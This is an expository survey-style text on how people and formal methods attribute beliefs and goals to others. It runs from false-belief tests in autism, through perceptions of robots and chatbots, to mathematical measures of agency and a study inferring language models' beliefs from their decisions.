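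A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who points to the basket has taken Sally's false belief into account. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story. In a second trial, the marble ends up in the experimenter's pocket.

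| Group | Number of children | Average age | Passed both trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | 23 (85%) |

Every child answered both control questions correctly, so none had forgotten where the marble had been. The 16 autistic children who failed always pointed to where the marble really was, even when it was in the experimenter's pocket, so they were not guessing or choosing a favourite place. General intellectual disability doesn't explain the result either, because the autistic children had a higher average verbal mental age (5 years 5 months) than the children with Down's syndrome (2 years 11 months). Baron-Cohen and his colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to use a theory of mind, though they noted that a small subgroup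 might be able to.

### Later work on autism

The four autistic children who passed were hard to reconcile with the idea that autistic people simply lack a theory of mind. In 1989, *The autistic child's theory of mind* reported a harder test for autistic children who could pass the simple one, with questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look. The autistic children did much worse than the comparison groups, and the paper proposed that autism might involve a delay in developing theory of mind. Baron-Cohen also called it a delay when he looked back on this early work in the magazine *The Psychologist*.

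Some autistic adults pass the harder test too. *Does the Study of Autism Justify Minimalist Innate Modularity?* (Baron-Cohen, 1999) says that these adults have trouble with subtler tasks, such as understanding a double bluff in a story or judging what someone is thinking from a photograph of the eyes. This may show that a milder difficulty persists. But if researchers respond to every pass by setting a harder test, it is unclear what result would count against the theory. The harder tests also demand more of other abilities.

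Even the simple test requires language and working memory as well as an understanding of beliefs, as Saxe and Baron-Cohen (2006) accept in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*. To separate these demands from theory of mind, researchers used a task introduced by Debbie Zaitchik in 1990 and described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Sally photographs a ball in a basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the photograph. Autistic children generally did better on this task than on the false-belief test, which suggests that their difficulty isn't just with following the story. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the photograph is an accurate record of the past, while Sally's belief in the false-belief test is wrong about the present.

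Differences between groups are also harder to interpret if some people have been misdiagnosed. *About the Specificity of a Theory of Mind Deficit in Autism* repeated the Sally and Anne test in German with 16 autistic people, 24 people with Down's syndrome and 20 typically developing preschool children. It concluded that clinical diagnosis did not distinguish precisely enough between early childhood autism and intellectual disability without autism.

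Other critics reject the theory altogether. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued in 2019 that important findings had failed to replicate and that different tests of theory of mind often give conflicting results. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people goes both ways, so the problem doesn't lie only in the autistic person. The 1985 result is good evidence that many autistic children have trouble with one kind of prediction at an age when others find it easy, but it doesn't establish that autistic people can't understand minds.

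### One module or several systems

Alan Leslie, who worked on the 1985 study, thought the theory-of-mind mechanism might be an innate module, a part of the mind specialised from birth for one kind of information. By 1999, Baron-Cohen defended the weaker view that simpler innate mechanisms direct infants towards eyes, actions and shared attention, and that the theory-of-mind mechanism could then develop partly through experience.

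He accepted several objections to the idea that theory of mind is a rich innate module. Using autism as proof both that theory of mind can fail and that it is normally a module would be circular. The module would also have to contain a complete set of mental concepts before the child had learned anything. Experience also seems to matter, since blind children may develop theory of mind later and birth order affects it.

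A general ability to learn doesn't explain everything either. Baron-Cohen describes an autistic academic who had trouble with theory of mind but not with executive function, the control of planning and attention. Some people with Tourette syndrome have the opposite profile. Such cases suggest that theory of mind is partly separate from other abilities in adults. Baron-Cohen acknowledges that they don't show whether it was separate from birth or became so through learning.

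In *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, Low, Apperly and colleagues propose that people have more than one system for attributing beliefs. An efficient system, which infants share, works automatically but only on certain kinds of problem. Other reasoning about beliefs takes more effort. This would explain why young children seem to expect people to act on false beliefs in some experiments but fail to predict that they will in others. It also suggests how an adult could immediately feel that a machine wants something and then decide, on reflection, that it doesn't.

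### When people explain robots by what they want

Serena Marchesi, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues introduced the InStance questionnaire in 2019 to measure how readily people take the intentional stance towards a robot. It consists of 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. Each story comes with two explanations of what iCub did, one mechanical and one in terms of mental states, and people move a slider towards the one they find more plausible.

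On average, people slightly preferred the mechanical explanations, but for some stories they preferred the mental ones. The questionnaire measures which explanation people prefer, which is close to what Dennett meant by taking a stance, but it doesn't measure whether they think iCub really has a mind.

Culture and personal belief also affect which mental states people attribute to robots. Freire and colleagues report work by Nicolas Spatola and others, who showed people scenes of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. East Asian participants who tended to see spirits in objects were more inclined to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Western participants with the same tendency were more inclined to attribute emotion, but not thought.

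### What people believe about chatbots

Chatbots use fluent language, a cue to mind that triangles and most robots lack. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that could hold a typed conversation, and some users credited it with understanding and empathy. Researchers now call this reaction the ELIZA effect.

Surveys suggest that many people take the possibility of conscious chatbots seriously. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming explained consciousness to people and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave an answer above zero. This is a low bar, because it includes people who think there is a one per cent chance as well as people who are certain.

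In a 2025 survey, also described by Shevlin, the Collective Intelligence Project asked more than 3,000 people in seventy countries more directly whether they had ever believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. About a third said they had. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, and Southern Europeans were more open to the idea. People who had believed it for only a few minutes could also answer yes, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of users believe it now.

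Shevlin separates ironic attributions of mind, which people make playfully, as they do with characters in a novel, from unironic ones, which they would sincerely stand by if asked. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, made a clearly unironic attribution in 2022 when he publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. He looked for a lawyer to represent its interests, and lost his job. Many users of companion apps may fall in between, or may not know how seriously they mean what they say.

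In the 2025 survey, people seemed more impressed by a chatbot that slowly changed its tone or asked unprompted questions than by simple statements of empathy. These are people's own accounts of what influenced them, which may be wrong. Lujain Ibrahim, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues instead varied a chatbot's behaviour in a 2025 experiment with about 1,100 people. Those who talked to a chatbot that behaved in a more human-like way also perceived it as more human-like. Common behaviours in the models they tested included expressing empathy and using the word "I". Most of the behaviours they tracked first appeared only after several exchanges, so a test with a single question and answer could miss much of what leads users to see a mind.

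### Whether knowing how it works helps

Heider and Simmel's students knew they were watching shapes in a film, but nearly all described a social scene. Freire and colleagues think people similarly get the impression of a mind behind coherent, responsive text, even when the text isn't good evidence of one. They call this linguistic pareidolia and compare it to seeing a face in a cloud. They suggest that knowing a chatbot is a computer program may not prevent this reaction, though they offer this as an argument, not an experimental result.

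Lemoine's case fits their suggestion, since he worked at the company that built LaMDA, but one case can't show how technical knowledge usually affects people's impressions of a chatbot. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more were more inclined to attribute experience to it. Frequent users don't necessarily understand how the system works, and people who already see a mind in it may use it more. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that the impression will fade as people get used to chatbots.

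It is also unclear whether people who learn how a chatbot works should stop attributing mental states to it. Shevlin, like List, thinks that a mechanical description needn't rule out a psychological one, whereas many critics conclude that a language model has no mental states because it "just" predicts the next word. Shevlin distinguishes "deep" concepts, whose application depends on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend on this much less. Someone who learns how a chatbot generates text might therefore reasonably stop attributing some mental states to it while still attributing beliefs.

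### Human-like design

Shevlin argues that people attribute minds to AI systems more often partly because companies have chosen to make the systems human-like. Designers can give a system a name, a voice or a face, have it take turns in conversation, and let it refer to itself as "I". Shevlin calls such systems anthropomimetic, meaning that they imitate humans.

Defenders of this kind of design point out that most people can't predict what a robot will do from its program. If the robot's behaviour invites them to think about what it wants and has noticed, they can predict it using a method they have practised since childhood. Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot Kismet, wanted people to treat it as if it had thoughts and feelings, and thought it only had to be believable for them to do so.

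People risk inferring far more than the cue supports. Someone who chats to a friendly delivery robot may assume that it understands why a parcel marked "confidential" shouldn't be left on an open desk. A human courier with the same manner probably would understand, so the prediction is natural, but the robot's friendliness is unrelated to how it handles parcels. Shevlin lists more serious harms. For example, some people trust or invest in AI companions because they wrongly believe that the companions have minds, and they may neglect their human relationships. Journalists have also linked companion chatbots to psychosis, suicides and attempted murders, often in cases where users believed they were talking to a conscious being.

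Both sides can be right, because cues differ in how much they reveal. Suppose the delivery robot turns painted eyes towards the corridor it is about to enter. The eyes will trigger the eye-direction detectors of people nearby, who can then step out of the way. The cue helps because the route planner controls the eyes. If the robot made a sad face whenever it was late, people might feel sorry for it without being able to predict anything from the face. In terms of Baron-Cohen's revised model, the eyes engage the mechanisms for working out what an agent will do, while the sad face engages the system for responding to its feelings.

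A designer could therefore use human-like cues that reflect the machine's plans and avoid those that only suggest feelings. This is harder with a chatbot, because the fluent language that makes it useful is also one of the strongest cues that lead people to see a mind in it.

Another common proposal is to tell people before they start that they are dealing with a machine. This prevents outright deception about who is speaking, but if Freire and colleagues are right about linguistic pareidolia, people may still respond to the machine as if it had a mind. Freire and colleagues also recommend describing systems by their specific capacities, and suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. Researchers could test whether changing the wording changes what users expect.

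### Doubting other people

People may also make the opposite mistake and see a machine where there is a person. Facal reports that the philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel called this "agentic distrust" at the IVADO symposium. Chatbots now converse so fluently that people often can't tell whether they are talking to a human, and Morin-Martel worries that people will start to suspect that anyone they talk to online is not a genuine agent.

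He draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between the participant and objective attitudes in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). When people take the participant attitude towards someone, they hold her answerable for what she does. They may resent her if she lets them down, expect an explanation, and forgive her if she apologises. When they take the objective attitude, they see her as something to manage, treat or avoid. Strawson thought that people sometimes take this attitude towards ordinary adults too, for example to escape the strain of being involved with them.

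Suppose a customer complains about a lost parcel, and a woman in the support office writes back to apologise. If he mistakes her for a chatbot, he may ignore the apology, or insult her to see whether he can get past the script. He would then be treating a person as an obstacle, and she can't easily prove that she is human, because a chatbot could also write "I'm a real person".

The customer can do all this while taking the intentional stance. He may predict the replies by assuming that whoever is answering "wants" to close the case and "believes" that the parcel is in Leeds. He doubts only that anyone is there who can owe him an explanation or be hurt by what he writes. Predicting someone by her beliefs and desires is therefore compatible with either of Strawson's attitudes, and being able to predict a machine this way does not by itself give people a reason to resent or forgive it.

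Morin-Martel identifies a risk but doesn't measure how often people make this mistake. The argument applies mainly to text and telephone calls, since people can still recognise one another face to face. Labelling chatbots would reduce the problem only if people could rely on the labels. The customer would have to take a missing label as good evidence that the woman in the support office is human.

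## Calculating whether a system is an agent and what it wants

A customer who mistakes a human support worker for a chatbot is relying on an impression. Researchers have tried to replace such impressions with calculations, so that two observers who start from the same assumptions reach the same answer. Some researchers assume that a system is an agent and calculate what it wants, while others test whether it is worth treating as an agent.

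### Inverse planning

Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what somebody did and works out the likely goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

- P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing any actions.
- P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act in this way.
- P(goal | actions) is how likely the goal is, given the actions.

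The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For every possible goal, the observer multiplies the two terms on the right, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

To fill in P(actions | goal), the observer has to assume something about how people choose. It would be too strict to assume that they always take the best action, because a single wrong turn would then rule out their real goal. A common solution is to make better actions more probable without making worse ones impossible:

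P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is zero, she acts at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best action.

Suppose a woman comes out of an office. The lift is to the right and the kitchen is to the left, and 70 per cent of people who come out go to the kitchen, while the other 30 per cent go to the lift. She takes a step to the right. Someone heading for the lift would do that 90 per cent of the time, and someone heading for the kitchen 10 per cent of the time. Multiplying the share of people who go to each place by the probability of a step to the right gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the lift and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the kitchen, so the probability that she wants the lift is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79 per cent. If the same probabilities apply to a second step to the right, it rises to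 about 97 per cent.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) credits Chris Baker and others with showing in 2009 that a program can infer people's intentions this way. But the method assumes that whatever it observes has a goal. If a draught blew an empty box along the corridor to the right, the same calculation would give a 97 per cent probability that the box was trying to reach the lift.

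### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues deal with this by adding a rival hypothesis. They call a system a device if the best way to describe it is by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent if the best way is by what it is trying to achieve. An observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be on each hypothesis and compares the two. If both were equally likely beforehand, then

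P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

Suppose something on a grid takes six steps east and arrives at a room. It could have been heading for any of eight rooms, and the other seven are all to the west. Under the agent hypothesis, the eight rooms are equally likely goals, and an agent makes the right move 90 per cent of the time. The probability of these six steps is then 1/8 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.066. The other seven goals add almost nothing, because every step would have been a mistake.

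If the device moves at random in one of four directions at each step, the probability of the same six steps is (1/4)⁶, or 1/4096. The steps are about 272 times as probable under the agent hypothesis.

Now suppose the alternative is that the device always moves in one fixed direction, with the four directions equally likely. The probability that all six steps go east is then 0.25, which is higher than under the agent hypothesis. With this alternative, the same six steps give the agent hypothesis a probability of only about 21 per cent.

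A wall across the direct route can distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose the shortest way round takes eight steps, with only one right move at each. If the system takes this route, it can't be a fixed-direction device, while the agent hypothesis gives the route a probability of 1/8 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.054. A more elaborate device, with a rule for turning at walls, might also take this route, but there are many such rules. If 64 of them were equally likely and only one produced the route, the route's probability under the device hypothesis would be 1/64, or about 0.016, which is still lower than under the agent hypothesis.

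Orseau and colleagues tried the comparison on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The device hypothesis allowed any rule that chose the next move based on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, more than 10¹⁴ rules in all. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Favoured hypothesis | Odds |
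|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is better evidence of agency than the direct one because it was longer, which gave more behaviour to explain, and no simple rule about walls explained it well. The random path fitted both hypotheses badly, so calling it a "device" means only that the device hypothesis fitted less badly.

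When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the comparison at first strongly favoured a device. It strongly favoured an agent once Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally. An observer who assumes that agents never change their goals could therefore fail to recognise one.

People judge informally that talk of beliefs and desires adds nothing to a description of a light switch, and the method puts a number on that judgement. It also explains why a purely reactive system can still be worth treating as an agent. One part of the Go program AlphaGo just maps each position to a move. Describing it as a device would take a very long list of numerical weights, but it is easy to say that it wants to win at Go. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on what the observer already knows and which descriptions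 the observer finds easy.

### Would it act differently if the world did?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that observing a system's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent. An observer should also ask what the system would do if its actions had different effects. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A company that sets its prices to make a profit, by contrast, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

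According to Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it selects actions, if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares, with cheese usually in the right-hand one. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise, so it does best to choose right. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and gives it many trials to learn this, a mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left. It will also switch if the experimenter moves the cheese instead of changing the ice.

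To separate the mouse's goal from its means, the experimenter could also make whether the mouse gets cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that, for most systems that learn by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished policy usually isn't.

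The delivery robot falls somewhere in between. It updates its map and changes its route if the building's managers permanently block a corridor, but it may keep turning the wrong way if someone swaps the wires to its left and right wheels. Because it adapts to some changes in the effects of its actions and not to others, classifying it only as "agent" or "not an agent" leaves out the most useful information, which is what changes it can adapt to.

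A chess program with a fixed policy would fail Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because if the rules changed so that bishops moved like rooks, it would keep playing by the old rules. Dennett would still count it as an intentional system.

Their test can find influence that a designer has overlooked. Suppose a company worries that its recommendation system will push users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. To prevent this, it rewards the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. But if the company built the model from records of how earlier users behaved, a change in how people's opinions shift would change the model, and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system would still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

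The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's position, the test will identify the position as the goal. These experiments are also much easier to run in a simulation than in an office.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prefer a measure that comes in degrees. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a known goal, the calculation has three steps:

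1. For each level of success the system could have, find the most random policy that reaches that level. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name "maximum-entropy goal-directedness".
2. Out of these policies, find the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the system's actions, and subtract the same figure for purely random choice.

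The first step stops the observer from assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal. It also allows for agents that aren't very good at getting what they want.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, the mouse can tell which, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a policy that chooses by coin toss, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because both are equally predictable from where the cheese is. A mouse that ignored the cheese would score zero.

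The score can never be above zero for a goal that the system can't affect, and doubling all the values in the goal doesn't change it. An observer who doesn't know the goal can search a class of possible goals for the one with the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid without being blown off a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the target. The best policy scored 37.8 when the target was one square, 16.8 when it was three, and 18.9 when it was four. Many policies would reach an easy goal by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. When the researchers searched for the goal instead of assuming it, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

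The search isn't guaranteed to find the best goal. With the one-square target, it averaged 34.3, although the real goal scored 37.8.

This measure compares a goal only with random choice, so it cannot favour the explanation that a system is a simple device. In the six-step example, a thing that always moves east perfectly matches the goal of reaching the eastern room and gets the highest possible score, 6 × ln 4, or about 8.3. Orseau and colleagues would say that it is probably a device, and Kenton and colleagues could find out by moving the room.

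MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers only the conditions in which someone has observed the system. A robot that has learned to head for the lit room would score just as well on the goal of reaching the recipient, as long as only the recipient has a light on. They suggest that changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from ones that merely coincide with them. But they object that Kenton and colleagues' test requires the experimenter to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", and that it can find an agent in a model with these labels but none in essentially the same model without them.

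Their own measure also depends on which goals the observer allows. If those include goals about a system's own actions, then any system that always responds the same way to the same situation is as goal-directed as possible, since its goal could be to do exactly what it does. They therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it produces.

### Every system can look like an agent

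McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how general this problem is. They study "as-if" agency, in which a system behaves as if it were an agent, whether or not it is one. Their observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She imagines an environment that the system might believe it is in, which need not resemble the real one, and an event that it might be trying to bring about. If the system's behaviour gives that event the best possible chance in that environment, she may attribute that belief and goal to the system.

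They prove that every system has at least one such attribution. For many systems it will be trivial, such as a goal that nothing the system does can affect, which makes all behaviour equally good. They also prove that some belief and goal would make a system's behaviour the only best one exactly when the system is deterministic, meaning that it never responds in two different ways after the same history.

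The proof that it is possible for all of these is simple. The observer can say that the thing that always moves east believes any step in another direction will ruin its chances for ever, which makes moving east the only sensible thing to do. Dennett did much the same with his lectern. The policy of a system that acts at random can't be uniquely best, because it is a mixture of several deterministic policies that would each do just as well.

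In the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that their results call into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose. If the observer allows every possible combination of belief and goal, a fixed-direction device also counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues avoided this result because they allowed only four goals and assumed that the triangle knew its surroundings. These restrictions are reasonable, but they mean that the answer depends largely on which beliefs and goals the observer allows.

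McGregor and colleagues also found that an observer can't always separate what a system believes from what it wants. Suppose a robot has to get a message to a receiver at least once. There is a 90 per cent chance that its first attempt worked and the receiver switched to channel A. Otherwise the receiver is still on channel B. The robot can't tell which. It should send the message again on channel B, because a receiver on channel A already has the message. An observer might well conclude that the robot believes the receiver is on channel B, although the robot's information puts the chance of that at only 10 per cent. The robot acts as if its first attempt failed because its next action matters only in that case.

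They don't think all attributions are equally good. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real system by a belief that it must act exactly as it does, and they list their theory's inability to rank attributions as a limitation. They suspect a way to rank them would involve limits on memory and computation.

### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". They hold that a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

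One of their arguments is that the observer can always make the goal more specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or just to stop being hungry. If the delivery robot takes a parcel to Ms Lee by noon, its goal might be to deliver it to her, to deliver it to her by noon, or to deliver it to her office, whoever is in it. An experimenter can test whether the goal involves Ms Lee or her office by asking her to sit somewhere else, but there will always be finer distinctions that the experimenter hasn't tested.

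Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse in a grid that has no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that searches hard looks no different from one that wanders about. They take this to show that the measure used by MacDermott and colleagues is too permissive, but they acknowledge that it would give both mice a score of zero. The stronger objection is that a hungry mouse looking for cheese that isn't there surely has a goal, which the measure would miss.

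Agents also respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Methods that treat everything around the agent as a passive environment avoid these calculations by leaving out what other agents expect.

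Some researchers hope to find goals by looking inside a system instead. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't store goals directly, since many arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted data points into groups and never had to plan or act. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that the fault may lie in the program that read the weights.

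A measurement depends on the observer's choices, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. The six-step example gives different answers for different devices, yet anyone who accepts the same hypotheses and prior probabilities must accept the same odds. Length measurements also depend on a choice of units, but people can convert metres into feet, whereas nobody has a rule for converting a score for one set of goals into a score for another.

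Rajcic and Søgaard's view would gain support if equally sensible choices of goals and alternatives ranked the same systems in quite different orders, and none of the rankings helped predict what the systems did in new surroundings. It would lose support if measures with different assumptions mostly agreed, and if a robot that scored high in one building reliably pursued the same goal in another. Most of the tests so far have used mice, triangles and small grids, which are too simple to settle this. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings, and recommend observing how systems behave in realistic simulations with several agents.

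### Assistance from a system that is unsure of the goal

Designers can use inverse planning without settling any of this, because they often know they are dealing with a person and have a short list of what she might want. An assistance system infers her goal from what she does and helps her reach it. Such a system usually should not act as if the most likely goal were certain.

In the example of the woman with the heavy box, the building can open the door to the lift lobby or the door to the kitchen. Opening the right door saves her 10 seconds, but opening the wrong one triggers a barrier that delays her by 60 seconds. After her first step, the probability that she wants the lift is 79 per cent, so opening that door would save 0.79 × 10 seconds and lose 0.21 × 60 seconds on average, a net loss of more than 4 seconds. The building should therefore wait. After her second step, the probability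 is 97 per cent, and opening the door would save her about 8 seconds on average. While it waits, the building can do things that help in either case, such as turning on the lights.

In 2015, Shervin Javdani, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Andrew Bagnell tested this approach in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. People steered a robot arm towards objects, and a program helped them without being told which object they wanted. Because the program took account of all the possible goals, it could start helping before it could predict any one of them with confidence. A more usual method predicts the goal first and then helps the person reach it. People finished their tasks faster and steered less with the new method, but their ratings of the two methods were mixed, and they described a trade-off between finishing quickly and staying in control.

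Researchers also study assistance as a game between a person and a robot, in which both want the same outcome but only the person knows what it is. The robot's only information about what would count as success is her behaviour, so it has a reason to wait, ask or accept correction. But if she knows that the robot is learning from her, she may exaggerate her actions to teach it, and a robot that assumes she is simply pursuing her goal will misread her.

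Assistance is also a difficult case for the tests of agency. When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a diagram of this game, the method wrongly identified the person and the robot as one agent because they shared a goal.

### Legible motion

A person can also use this inference to work out what a robot is going to do. A robot's motion is legible if someone watching can tell early on where it is heading. Legible motion differs from predictable motion, which is how people would expect the robot to move if they already knew its goal. In terms of the formula, predictable motion has a high P(actions | goal), and legible motion has a high P(goal | actions).

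Suppose the delivery robot enters a hall with two doors at the far end, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right. It wants the left door and can reach it by several equally short routes on a grid, some starting straight ahead and others starting left. A person watching thinks both doors are equally likely. If the robot first goes straight ahead, she learns nothing, because that is a good first move towards either door. If it first goes left, she can be 90 per cent sure that it wants the left door, because she would expect that step 45 per cent of the time from a robot heading for the left door and 5 per cent of the time from one heading for the right door. Going left first makes the robot's route no longer than going straight ahead first.

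On an open floor, where the robot can travel diagonally, the shortest route is a straight line, but a legible route has to curve a little to the left. The robot takes slightly longer on the legible route so that people can get out of its way sooner.

Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa tested the difference between predictable and legible motion in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). They showed people videos of a reach towards one of two objects, and asked them to stop the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. Some reaches were direct, while others were designed to be legible and curved away from the object that was not the target. People generally identified the target earlier when the reach was legible.

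People in the experiment had only two objects to consider and nothing to do except watch. In an office, the robot would also need to know which destinations people have in mind. A visitor who doesn't realise there is a door on the right has no reason to read the curve as a sign that the robot is avoiding that door, and may just think the robot can't drive straight.

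## Whether beliefs and desires predict what language-model agents do

Someone who sees a robot curve towards the left-hand door has to guess its goal, but can usually assume that it has detected both doors. An observer of a language-model agent often has to guess both its goal and the information it is acting on. Researchers can simplify the problem by giving a language model a goal and testing whether a single belief would account for its answers.

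### Sixteen questions about one patient

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models in this way, using three kinds of case, each with an unknown yes-or-no fact. In the first, the model received a patient's age, body mass index and medical history, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it received part of the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third, it received a description of a social science experiment, and the unknown was whether the average result would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

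There were 500 cases of each kind, and the researchers asked 16 separate questions about every case. Three questions asked how likely the fact was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a decision under stated conditions, which came in three framings:

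- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise.

These instructions are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 20 per cent. A model that puts the probability at 15 per cent should therefore decline the bet and, under either of the other instructions, not screen the patient. If a winning bet were worth nine points, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent and the model should accept the bet, because the average gain would be 9 × 0.15 − 0.85 = 0.5 points.

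Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number *z* for each case, between 0 and 1, from which they could predict all 16 answers. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief. For decisions, they used the formula

ln [P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β × ln [*z* / (1 − *z*)]

Each question has its own α and β. Together they set the threshold, the value of *z* at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. β also measures how sharply the answers change around the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent and *z* is 30 per cent. The model answers "yes" about 90 per cent of the time if β is 4, but only about 57 per cent of the time if β is 0.5.

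β has to be positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any pattern of answers at all, and finding one would be as uninformative as finding a belief for Dennett's lectern.

### How well one number predicted the answers

The researchers estimated α and β on some cases and made predictions about others. They inferred *z* from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases in which the model had answered differently and checking whether they had ranked the two answers correctly. For the most capable models, they ranked about 80 to 95 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The squared error of their predictions was also 60 to 90 per cent lower than that from always predicting the average answer. Less capable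 models were much harder to predict. Giving each case two numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

In a harder test, the researchers used the formula to predict decisions in a framing or kind of case they had not fitted it to. The predictions were good for the most capable models but much worse for the others. Someone who has seen how a capable model decides about werewolves can therefore predict quite well how it will decide about patients, but would have to study a weaker model separately in each setting.

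Some philosophers doubt that anyone can measure a language model's degree of belief. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street object to asking a model for a probability because randomness in text generation affects the answer. Smolin and Wilder treat the answer as a noisy measurement of the belief, not the belief itself. For the best models, this one number predicted each of the model's other answers more than 90 per cent as well as all the remaining answers together did, so the noise can't be very damaging in these tasks.

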